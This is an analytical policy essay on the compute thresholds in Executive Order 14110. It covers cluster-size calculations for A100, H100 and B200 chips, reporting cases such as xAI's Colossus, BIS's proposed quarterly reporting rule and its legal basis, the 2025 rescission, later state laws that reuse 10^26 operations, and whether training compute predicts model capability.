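The low threshold might still have helped the government find developers to question. Only 2.3% of the models in the 2026 database had a reported evaluation of dangerous abilities, and most of those were large language models. The order required developers to report existing red-team results, but the developers of many biological models would have had none to report. The largest models were a partial exception, since EvolutionaryScale removed some viral and other pathogen-related sequences from the training data for the open version of its model, and the Arc Institute did the same for Evo 2.

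The order also told agencies that fund life-science research to require grant recipients to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. This safeguard applied regardless of a model's size. The Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* notes that a later order, Executive Order 14292, renewed the funding condition.

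## The threshold for large computing clusters

The order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second applied to computing clusters whether or not anyone had trained a large model on them. A cluster needed about 101,000 NVIDIA H100 chips to reach it in 16-bit arithmetic. xAI's Colossus cluster opened in 2024 with 100,000 H100s.

### Why the government wanted to know about hardware

In its 2024 proposal in the Federal Register, BIS wanted to count both the companies developing dual-use models and those with "the computing hardware necessary" to do so. Officials could use that count to decide whether to stimulate development.

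Hardware is also easier to check than a model. A company has to buy the chips and arrange the power supply before it can start a training run, and a building that draws 150 megawatts is hard to hide.

AI developers often don't own the chips they use. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, note that xAI trained Grok-2 on Oracle's cloud. Epoch AI now lists Colossus as owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and used by Anthropic. The order allowed for this by requiring anyone who possessed a large enough cluster to report it, though few universities or individuals could have afforded one. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware for 200,000 chips at Colossus cost $7 billion, so a cluster at the threshold would have cost about $3.5 billion.

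Public sources could not have replaced the reports. Pilz and colleagues tried to find every AI supercomputer and collected about 500 from 2019 to 2025, which they estimate make up only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity. Companies, which publish less than governments do, owned about 40% of the computing power in their data in 2019 and 80% in 2025. They suggest mandatory reporting of the largest clusters as one remedy.

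### The conditions

The first condition was that the machines be "physically co-located in a single datacenter". The order does not define a datacenter. A company with 60,000 H100s in each of two neighboring buildings would have one cluster above the threshold if the whole campus counts as a datacenter, but two clusters below it if each building counts separately. Pilz and colleagues faced the same choice and considered grouping machines by building, by campus, by distance, or with no limit on distance. They chose the campus, partly because a single-building rule would miss well-connected machines next door, but found that public reports seldom show where a facility ends.

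The second condition required the machines to be "transitively" connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s. If machine A has a link to B, and B has one to C, then A and C count as connected even without a cable between them. Large clusters all connect machines this way, through switches. The condition excluded loose collections of servers but probably very few AI clusters. In its benchmark comparisons, NVIDIA uses 200 Gbit/s links to connect A100 chips and 400 Gbit/s links to connect H100s.

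The last condition was a "theoretical maximum computing capacity" of 10^20 operations per second. This is the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each, which an owner can calculate from a purchase order. A chip therefore counts at its full peak speed even if its software is poor. Pilz and colleagues cite an analysis that found AMD's MI300X less useful than the H100 for large-scale training, although the MI300X has a higher theoretical speed.

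The words "for training AI" also matter because they rule out the usual way of ranking supercomputers. The Top500 list uses a test in 64-bit arithmetic, which is far more precise than AI training needs. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku are fairly close on that test, at 5.6 × 10^17 and 4.4 × 10^17 operations per second. But Eagle is almost seven times as fast as Fugaku in 8-bit arithmetic, because it contains AI chips and Fugaku does not.

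### How many chips make 10^20

The A100 was the standard chip for training AI when OpenAI built GPT-4. NVIDIA gives its 16-bit peak as 312 trillion operations per second.

10^20 ÷ (3.12 × 10^14) ≈ 320,500 chips

NVIDIA advertises a speed of 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the H100. According to a footnote in a copy of the data sheet, this figure is with sparsity, and the speed is half as high without it.

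10^20 ÷ (9.895 × 10^14) ≈ 101,100 chips

The doubled speed assumes that half the values in a calculation are zero and the chip can skip them. In an example on slides from ALCF (2021), the supercomputing center at Argonne National Laboratory, sparsity makes an A100 only 50% faster at running a finished language model, rather than training one. A model in training does not ordinarily have half its values at zero, so the doubled speed is a poor measure of training capacity.

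NVIDIA's B200, which reached customers in large numbers in 2025, has a 16-bit peak of about 2,250 trillion operations per second without sparsity. Halving the precision doubles the peak speed of all three chips, as does counting sparsity.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit, or 16-bit with sparsity | 8-bit with sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 320,500 | 160,300 | 80,100 |
| H100 | 101,100 | 50,500 | 25,300 |
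| B200 | 44,400 | 22,200 | 11,100 |

The order did not specify a numerical precision or mention sparsity, so 30,000 H100s had less than a third of the computing capacity that required reporting on one reading and exceeded the threshold on another.

In the week Biden signed the order, the trade publication Data Center Dynamics pointed out that the figure could refer to 64-bit, 32-bit, 16-bit or 8-bit operations. It said 16-bit was most likely because AI companies usually report their speeds that way. The 64-bit reading would have made the threshold almost meaningless. An H100 performs at most 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so a cluster would have needed about 1.5 million of them to reach the threshold.

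The choice between 16-bit and 8-bit is harder. The order's wording leans toward 8-bit, because a theoretical maximum is most naturally the highest speed available and the order counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones. The phrase "for training AI" limits the choice to formats used for training, but 8-bit qualifies because NVIDIA sold the H100's 8-bit format partly as a way to train models faster. However, most developers in 2023 still trained in 16-bit, and Pilz and colleagues could not establish when 8-bit training became widespread. Officials who wanted to know what a cluster could do in practice would have used the 16-bit figure.

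Tim Fist's interpretation in the CNAS annotations shows how easy it is to mix up the readings of the threshold. He put the threshold at around three times the capacity OpenAI had probably used for GPT-4. The leaked figure for GPT-4 is about 25,000 A100s, which have a combined 16-bit peak of 7.8 × 10^18 operations per second. The threshold is thirteen times that. The ratio is close to three only at the A100's highest advertised speed, 8-bit with sparsity. Fist may have started from a different number of chips, so this doesn't prove how he calculated the ratio.

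BIS already had a measure that adjusts for number format. Its export controls on AI chips multiply a chip's speed by the number of bits in the format, so an H100 scores about the same in 8-bit as in 16-bit. Neither the order nor the proposed rule used that measure for clusters.

### From speed to finished work

A cluster exactly at the threshold takes about 11.6 days to perform 10^26 operations at its theoretical maximum speed, or about 33 days at a more realistic 35% utilization. A cluster of 50,500 H100s reaches the threshold only if 8-bit operations are counted. If it were used to train in 16-bit, 10^26 operations would take about 66 days at the same utilization.

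These times are short for a large training run, so there was a gap between the two thresholds. A developer training for 90 days at 35% utilization could reach 10^26 operations with about 37,000 H100s. At 16-bit precision, that cluster has a little over a third of the speed that required a report. The developer would still have had to report the model, so the government would have heard of the project. But if officials hoped to use cluster reports as an independent check on model reports, the cluster threshold was about three times too high.

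The gap mattered more for foreign customers of American cloud providers, because the interim test in section 4.2(c) of the order, as published in the Federal Register, required a model to meet both thresholds. A foreign company could have avoided meeting the test by renting 40,000 H100s for three months.

A cluster could also exceed the threshold without anyone using it for a large model. Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025 the largest company-owned clusters were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required, measuring each cluster in its fastest number format. A cluster report therefore indicated only what someone could train there.

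### Colossus

xAI built Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, and trained Grok-3 there. Epoch AI dates its launch to August 2024 and first lists it with the capacity of 100,000 H100s on 2 September.

100,000 × 9.895 × 10^14 ≈ 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second

That is 1% below the threshold. In 8-bit the figure is 1.98 × 10^20, about twice the threshold, and in 8-bit with sparsity it is four times the threshold. The order did not specify which of these figures to use, so it is unclear whether the cluster on which xAI took Grok-3 past the general threshold was large enough to report.

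The 1% margin is unreliable because "100,000" is a round number, and another 1,100 chips would have put Colossus over the threshold in 16-bit. xAI soon added many more. Epoch AI lists the site at 200,000 H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one H100) on 17 February 2025, four weeks after Trump rescinded the order. Pilz and colleagues think the enlarged cluster probably had 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, for a total of 1.98 × 10^20 in 16-bit. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed.

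The February date is probably late. xAI released Grok-3 that day, which suggests that the date marks an announcement. Pilz and colleagues expect most opening dates in their own dataset to be a few weeks to a few months late for the same reason. And if xAI had still had only 100,000 chips on 20 January, it would have had to install the other 100,000 in 28 days. Colossus almost certainly passed 10^20 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic while the order was in force, some time between September 2024 and January 2025. The remaining doubt is whether xAI had connected the new chips to the old ones by then, since machines on separate networks would have counted as separate clusters.

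The duty to report may have begun even earlier, because it covered anyone developing a potential large-scale cluster. An owner with 100,000 chips who starts work on another 100,000 is clearly developing one.

### Other clusters by January 2025

In June 2023, a few months before Biden signed the order, the fastest AI supercomputer known to Pilz and colleagues was Frontier, a government machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Its peak 16-bit performance was 1.44 × 10^19 operations per second, about a seventh of the threshold. The table shows the largest sites that followed. It treats every H100-equivalent as an H100, which is only approximate for Google and Amazon because they use their own chips.

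| Site | Date | H100s or equivalents | 16-bit peak | 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta GenAI 2024a | June 2024 | 24,576 | 2.4 × 10^19 | 4.9 × 10^19 |
| Microsoft, Goodyear (used by OpenAI) | Mid-2024 | 40,000 to 100,000 | 4.0 to 9.9 × 10^19 | 0.8 to 2.0 × 10^20 |
| Google, Papillion | 11 August 2024 | 80,000 | 7.9 × 10^19 | 1.6 × 10^20 |
| xAI, Colossus | 2 September 2024 | 100,000 | 9.9 × 10^19 | 2.0 × 10^20 |
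| xAI, Colossus enlarged | By 17 February 2025 | 200,000 | 2.0 × 10^20 | 4.0 × 10^20 |
| Amazon, New Carlisle (used by Anthropic) | 23 June 2025 | 300,000 | 3.0 × 10^20 | 5.9 × 10^20 |

The figures for Goodyear are the range Epoch AI gave when it estimated the cost of training GPT-4.5. The dates for Google, xAI and Amazon are when each site became the largest that Epoch AI tracks.

Measured in 16-bit arithmetic, no site in the table had reached the threshold by early September 2024, when BIS was about to publish its estimate that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. Measured in 8-bit arithmetic, Google and xAI had passed it, and Microsoft probably had too. An official using the 16-bit figures could honestly have put the lower end of the estimate at zero.

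Meta's case is the least clear. The cluster in the table falls below the threshold on every reading, reaching only 9.7 × 10^19 even at 8-bit speeds with sparsity. But Mark Zuckerberg told investors in October 2024 that Meta was training Llama 4 on more than 100,000 H100s. If those chips were in one datacenter, Meta may have been the second company to cross the threshold at 16-bit speeds. Epoch AI's list of record-holders has no Meta site from that period, possibly because the chips were spread over several sites or because Colossus was already larger.

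According to public estimates compiled by Pilz and colleagues, Microsoft had between 475,000 and 855,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and Meta had 350,000, both several times the threshold. Both companies divided their chips among many sites, so these totals do not show whether either had a single cluster above the threshold. The dataset includes less than 5% of Google's H100s and none of Amazon's, so it cannot rule out another large cluster at either company.

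Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first led the list five months after the rescission. A site of 300,000 H100-equivalents takes more than five months to plan and build, so Amazon was probably "developing" a reportable cluster in January 2025 even if it did not yet possess one.

### The largest sites of 2026

Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since Colossus opened. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that xAI's next site, Colossus 2, would have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026.

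1.4 million × 9.895 × 10^14 ≈ 1.4 × 10^21 operations per second

That is 14 times the threshold at 16-bit precision and 28 times at 8-bit. It is also well above the trend that Pilz and colleagues fitted in 2025, which implied a leading cluster of about 500,000 H100-equivalents by June 2026.

A November 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page still calls Colossus 2 the largest data center in the world by computing capacity. It comes second by electrical power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts New Carlisle at about 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment, Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. Colossus 2 presumably gets more computing from each watt than New Carlisle.

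Reaching the threshold no longer sets the leaders apart. The same November report estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 and presents this as a sign of how far China is behind. If Colossus 2 has reached its projected size, 7% of its capacity is about 98,000 H100-equivalents, almost exactly as many as Colossus had in September 2024.

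Power use gives a rough idea of how many sites now qualify. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Pilz and colleagues double that to allow for the rest of the server and the network, so the 101,000 H100s needed to reach the threshold would use about 144 megawatts. Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment, an average of 159 megawatts each. A site of average size would therefore pass the threshold even if all its chips were H100s. This does not mean that most sites qualify, because a few very large ones raise the average and some are under 50 megawatts. But newer chips need less power for the same speed, and probably dozens of sites qualify.

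### What the proposed rule changed

BIS kept the figure of 10^20 in its September 2024 proposal but revised the conditions around it. It replaced "of 10^20", which could be read as covering only clusters of exactly that speed, with "greater than". It also specified speeds "without sparsity", which removed one of the two sources of uncertainty in the table of chips. No one could any longer count 50,500 H100s as reaching the threshold by using NVIDIA's headline 16-bit figure, which assumes sparsity. The proposal still did not name a precision, so Colossus in its original form could be counted as 1% under the threshold at 16-bit precision or about twice the threshold at 8-bit.

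Raising the network speed threshold from 100 to 300 Gbit/s placed it between the speeds of the links NVIDIA used for A100s and the faster ones it used for H100s. BIS gave no reason for the change. It would have exempted older clusters, though there is no sign that anyone had the 320,500 A100s needed for this to matter. It is also unclear whether 300 Gbit/s referred to one link or to all of a machine's links combined. A server with eight A100s, each with its own 200 Gbit/s link, has 1,600 Gbit/s in total. The network is also the easiest part of a cluster to change later. Pilz and colleagues estimate that upgrading it costs around 10 to 20% as much as the whole system, so they count clusters with enough chips even if the network is too slow for efficient training.

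BIS's largest revision was to drop the requirement that the machines be in a single datacenter. Developers had already given it a possible reason to do so. According to reports cited by Pilz and colleagues, Google trained Gemini 1.0 across several AI supercomputers, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5. Under the order's wording, a company with 60,000 H100s in each of three cities had no reportable cluster at 16-bit precision, although together the chips could have performed 10^26 operations in under three weeks at 35% utilization. Pilz and colleagues expect more training of this kind, because a single site that kept up with the growth trend would need 9 gigawatts by 2030, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce.

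Without the single-datacenter condition, only the network determined which machines formed a cluster, and BIS described that network in two ways. The preamble refers to machines connected by "networking of over 300 Gbit/s", and the regulation's text refers to "data center networking". If the second phrase means the network inside a datacenter, the single-datacenter condition in effect still applies, and the company with chips in three cities still has nothing to report. If it includes fast lines between datacenters, the word "transitively" could make a large cloud provider's whole fleet one cluster, because lines faster than 300 Gbit/s link its sites. Microsoft would then have had a single cluster of at least 475,000 H100s, most of which never worked on the same model, and it is unclear what location it should have reported.

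The proposal also left unclear whether owners of existing clusters would have to report them. The order covered anyone who possessed a cluster, while the regulation's text covered "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" one. An owner who had finished building before the rule took effect would no longer be doing any of these. BIS probably did not intend this gap, since under the preamble companies that "have developed" large clusters would have to submit information. The topics BIS listed for its follow-up questions all concern models and do not include a cluster's location or total computing power, the two facts the order had called for. The list was not exhaustive, so BIS could have added those questions when it wrote to an owner.

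## Reporting in practice, the 2025 rescission and the later use of the figures

Executive Order 14110 led to one known round of mandatory reporting, a survey that BIS sent to AI companies in January 2024. BIS then proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports, but it had not adopted it when President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. An export rule and two state laws have since used the figure of 10^26 operations.

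### The January 2024 survey

BIS issued the survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline. In its proposed rule in the Federal Register, it described the recipients as companies "identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models". It did not name them or say how many there were.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the survey the same day at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. According to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*, she said companies would have to tell the government "every time they train a new large language model" and share their safety results. The order's thresholds covered far fewer models than that. For example, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10^23 operations, less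 than 1% of the general threshold. Raimondo did not say what the government might do with the answers.

Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) listed the reporting requirement among the 90-day tasks that agencies had completed. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public", as Carrier Management (2024) reported. Officials could use the survey to learn about a company's safety tests, but it gave them no power to stop a release.

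That October, the Department of Commerce briefly described the answers in *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). Companies had reported the results of their red-team tests, their plans to train powerful models, and their large computing clusters capable of such training. The department again named no company and gave no figures.

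This does not show that any company had passed a threshold. A month earlier, BIS had said that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds, which is compatible with the later statement. A cluster can be "capable" of performing 10^26 operations in three months and still be well below the cluster threshold. The companies' plans could have been for models they had not started training.

The survey also came too early to cover the most important events of 2024, except as plans. OpenAI probably began training GPT-4.5 in May, and xAI opened Colossus in August. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may have asked companies for updates privately, since the order required information "on an ongoing basis". But BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) calls the January exercise a "pilot survey", and the agency's proposed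 rule would have made companies report anything that had changed since they answered. Both suggest that BIS did not yet have a regular system for updates.

Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act prohibits the government from publishing companies' answers unless the President determines that withholding them would be contrary to the national defense. This prohibition comes from the statute, so it did not end with the order. No one outside the government and the companies can check whether OpenAI or xAI reported a model above 10^26 operations.

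### How quarterly reporting would have worked

Under the rule BIS proposed in September 2024, a company that was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations, or planned to within six months, would first have had to email BIS a notice by the next quarterly date (15 January, 15 April, 15 July or 15 October). The same applied to a company acquiring or developing a large enough cluster. The law firm Steptoe (2024) thought the notice could be fairly general, because the proposal set no standard format for it.

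BIS would then have sent the company questions about its training plans, its protection of model weights, its red-team results and other safety matters. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to fix any incomplete answer and seven days to answer any clarifying questions. It could have asked for more time only for the clarifying questions.

Suppose the rule had been in force in 2025 and a company planned a single three-month run of 2 × 10^26 operations starting on 1 September. The dates on which BIS writes to the company are invented because the proposal set no deadlines for it.

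| Date | What the company would have had to do |
|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | Notify BIS of the planned run |
| 31 May 2025 | Answer BIS's questions, if BIS sent them on 1 May |
| 24 June 2025 | Resubmit, if BIS told it on 10 June that the answers were incomplete |
| 8 July 2025 | Answer clarifying questions, if BIS sent them on 1 July |
| 15 July 2025 | Notify BIS again, because the run is still planned |
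| 15 October 2025 | Notify BIS that the run is under way |
| 15 January 2026 | Notify BIS of the part of the run that took place since October |
| 15 April 2026 to 15 October 2027 | Affirm each quarter, seven times in all, that it has nothing to report |

One training run would have involved eleven emails over two and a half years, although the last seven, the affirmations, could each have been a single sentence. If the company had started another large run during that time, it would have had to restart the seven affirmations.

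BIS would have learned of this run four and a half months before it began. A company that decided later could have finished its run before it had to notify BIS. If it decided on 20 April to start a run on 1 May and finished by the end of June, its first notice would have been due on 15 July. Such a run is physically possible, since a cluster of 100,000 H100s can pass 10^26 operations in about a month, but few developers would plan one in ten days. A more likely case is a company that planned a run of 8 × 10^25 operations, liked the results and kept going to 1.2 × 10^26. The proposal would have allowed it to continue training before notifying BIS.

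The proposal applied to "covered U.S. persons", which included American citizens and permanent residents, people located in the United States, and organizations formed under American law, along with their foreign branches. Steptoe noticed that the definition did not mention subsidiaries. A company's Dublin branch would have been covered, but apparently not its Irish subsidiary. An American developer might have avoided notification by having an Irish subsidiary conduct the training run, unless the American citizens working on the run counted as conducting it themselves. BIS probably did not intend either result.

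BIS estimated that the survey would take new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year, about the working time of two and a half full-time employees. It planned to collect the information under its existing approval for surveys of American industry. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it.

A company that failed to report risked a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison, according to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development* (2024). The fine would have been trivial for a developer spending about $140 million on computing for a run of 10^26 operations, and the possibility of prison or a legal order to produce the information would have mattered more.

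The rule would not have let BIS order a company to change anything. Steptoe expected that companies might still review their security and testing before answering, because their answers could influence later policy. Mayer Brown, another law firm, also thought the reports could lead to further licensing controls. BIS did announce export controls on model weights about four months later.

The public had until 11 October 2024 to comment. Hinckley Allen, in *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*, counted only 50 comments and expected a final rule in the coming months. Chaudhry (2024), in *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, commented on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. He asked BIS to expand the quarterly reports, give workers at AI companies a confidential way to pass on information, and set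 up a registry of chips. The registry would have shown officials where large numbers of chips were, whether or not the owners considered them a reportable cluster.

### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Most objections to the reporting duty concerned its legal basis. At a budget hearing in June 2024, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told Raimondo that the Defense Production Act was meant for securing supplies in wartime. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024) recounts the exchange from the critics' side.

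At another hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives, a member argued more broadly that Congress had not authorized the administration to regulate AI differently from other technologies, and that the order used emergency powers to do it anyway. The member also objected that companies would have to regularly hand over sensitive test results and notify the government when they were only considering a new system.

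BIS's best reply to the wartime argument is the wording of the act. The act lets the President require reports from "any person" as needed to administer it, expressly including information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Its definition of national defense covers homeland security and space as well as military production, and none of these provisions depends on a war. The power to gather information is worded to cover much more than supply problems, though critics could fairly say that Congress had those in mind when it wrote the act.

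The administration also pointed to past practice. Alan Estevez, the under secretary in charge of BIS, said the quarterly reports would build on the agency's "long history" of surveying the defense industry. Raimondo answered Obernolte by citing other uses of the act, such as for semiconductors. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation complained that those uses didn't justify using it for AI. The semiconductor comparison is stronger than the foundation acknowledged, because BIS had recently surveyed that industry under the same regulations it wanted to extend to AI.

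But past surveys had covered different subjects. In the Federal Register, BIS listed employment, supply chains, finances, production, research spending and export controls, and added that some surveys include "a few non-standard questions". Almost everything the order required about AI models fell outside that list. A chipmaker's production capacity directly affects whether the military can get chips, but test results showing whether a chatbot helps people make biological weapons have a much weaker connection to supply, so BIS had to argue that officials needed them to decide what countermeasures to fund.

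The proposal also went beyond a survey by making reporting permanent. Skadden's *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty* (2024) explains that BIS already had the authority to survey industry, and that the proposal would add mandatory periodic reports to its regulations. The act's reference to requiring "reports" supports this addition, but a company could have argued that an "industry study" has to end.

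The government's case was therefore strongest for a single survey of training plans and computing clusters, which is close to an ordinary study of industrial capacity, and weakest for a permanent duty to submit safety tests. No court ruled on the question while the order was in force, and people continued to argue about how far the act could go. The Center for American Progress' *The White House Chapter* listed the act among the existing powers that a White House could use on AI, and Mehra (2025), in the Mercatus Center policy brief *Executive Orders on AI*, discussed how a president could apply it lawfully.

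### Foreign customers of American clouds

Neither the survey nor the proposed rule would have applied to a foreign company that trained a model on rented American chips. Section 4.2(c) of the order covered this case by requiring cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models useful for malicious cyber activity. The report had to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run.

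The section also covered resellers, which buy cloud capacity and sell it on. A foreign reseller would have had to report such customers to the American provider, which would have passed the report to Commerce. Providers would have had to stop supplying resellers that refused. Without these rules, a foreign developer could have avoided being reported by renting through a reseller.

This reporting duty had a different legal basis from the others. As published in the Federal Register, the order bases it on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate foreign transactions during a declared national emergency. President Barack Obama had declared that emergency in 2015 over malicious cyber activity. Objections to using the Defense Production Act therefore did not apply to this duty.

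The interim test for these reports combined the general and cluster thresholds, but Raimondo again described the plan more broadly. According to the Washington Examiner's *Raimondo considers cloud reporting rules for foreign AI developers*, she said cloud companies would have to report any foreign entity that trained a large language model on their services.

Commerce published its proposal in January 2024 but had not finalized it when Trump rescinded the order. The rescission removed the instruction to collect reports on foreign training runs but left in place the older plan to make cloud providers check who their foreign customers are. That plan came from Executive Order 13984, which Trump had signed in January 2021, on the last full day of his first term.

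### The rescission

Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions" (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The reporting duty ended without a transition period. If BIS had finalized its rule by the end of 2024, the first quarterly notices would have been due on 15 January, five days before the order ended.

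Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The text, which Counsel Stack reproduces, made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It also required officials to review agency actions under Executive Order 14110 and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy.

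BIS never finalized the proposed rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as a proposal in mid-November 2024, two months before the rescission (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). Because a proposed rule isn't binding, companies never had to file the quarterly reports it described. The rescission also removed the basis in the order for the separate survey BIS had promised for biological models.

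The rescission ended the instruction to collect reports, but BIS kept its power to survey industry. The Defense Production Act gives that power to the President, who delegated it to the Commerce Department in 2012 through Executive Order 13603. BIS's proposed rule cited the Act and that order as well as Executive Order 14110. In early 2025 the agency could in principle have sent AI companies another survey with the same questions, but the new President did not want one.

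Commerce also never replaced the order's interim thresholds, so the October 2023 figures remained in place until the order ended. The 2024 proposal came closest, but it would have kept 10^26 and 10^20 and changed only the conditions for clusters.

### Later uses of 10^26

Five days before the rescission, BIS published an export rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It would have required a license to send many countries the weights of certain closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Openly published weights were exempt. The rule relied on export-control law, so it remained in place after Executive Order 14110 ended. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime.

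California adopted the same figure in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. This total includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The federal order had left open whether such later work counted. The law's heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a smaller company that trained a model above the threshold would have fewer duties.

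New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law, including the same $500 million revenue test. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. A developer that keeps records for California will already have most of the information needed to tell whether New York's law covers a model.

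The federal government has tried to limit laws of this kind. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a December 2025 order that calls for national legislation to override state AI laws that "stifle innovation". The order also directs federal regulators to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law, so the figures in California's and New York's laws did not change.

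Trump returned to the subject most directly in Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June 2026 and which does not use training compute. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for testing how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence and the security of military networks, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

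Developers take part voluntarily. They can ask the government whether a model they are working on is covered and, if it is, give officials access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Under the 2023 order, a company had to disclose its plans and test results, but it did not have to let officials use the model.

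The Congressional Research Service warned that the voluntary system could miss important models if major developers decline to take part or if the government defines covered models too narrowly. Because the process is classified, outsiders may also be unable to tell which models qualify. They could at least estimate this if there were a public threshold of computing operations, such as 10^26.

The service also mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 gave officials no power to do that.

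## Whether training compute picked out the models the order was aimed at

Since officials never explained the choice of 10^26 operations, the case for the general threshold has to come from outside defenders. It rests on four premises:

1. Models trained with more compute are more capable, including at dangerous tasks.
2. A developer knows how much compute a model will take before training it.
3. A figure just above the largest existing models leaves everyone else alone.
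4. Officials keep the figure there by updating it.

*Training Compute Thresholds*, by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, gives the fullest defense of compute thresholds. More compute tends to lower a model's loss (its error in predicting data), a lower loss tends to mean more ability, and more ability tends to mean more risk. Because these are only tendencies, Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, but they think it is good enough for a first filter. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins its ecological risk assessments similarly, by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. By that standard the order used its threshold properly, since crossing it led only to disclosure.

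This defense narrows the criticism mainly to dangerous models below the threshold, which no one has to report. A harmless model above it is a much smaller problem, because its developer only has to do some paperwork.

### Does more compute mean more capability?

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single capability scale using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then related capability to training compute:

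Capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from adding compute without changing the training recipe, and b is the quality of the recipe. Comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama gave an average estimate of 0.168 for k. Ten times as much compute therefore adds about 0.39 to a model's score. For comparison, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

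So more compute does increase capability if the recipe stays the same. But among the most capable models, better recipes added about 0.30 a year. At that rate, sixteen months of better recipes add as much as a tenfold increase in compute. The table lists the scores beside Epoch AI's compute estimates.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.60 |
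| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.81 |
| o1, high setting | December 2024 | Probably at most 6.5 × 10^25 | 2.28 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | About 4 × 10^26 | 2.09 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26, speculative | 2.26 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 5 × 10^26 | 2.51 |
| GPT-5, high setting | August 2025 | About 6 × 10^25 | 2.65 |

GPT-5 has the highest score in the table, with roughly an eighth of Grok 4's compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended thresholds on the grounds that frontier language models "have consistently been those trained with the most compute". That was a fair description of GPT-3 and GPT-4, but it became unreliable in late 2024. Ho and colleagues found that every model that set a new high on their scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

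The same equation gives a rough estimate of the capability that 10^26 operations represented when Biden signed the order. Scaling GPT-4's training up to 10^26 operations would add 0.26 to its score, and seven months of improvements in training methods would add another 0.17, for a total of about 2.0. OpenAI released o1-mini within eleven months of the order, in September 2024. It scores 2.16 on its high setting, above this estimate, although OpenAI probably trained it with well under 10^26 operations.

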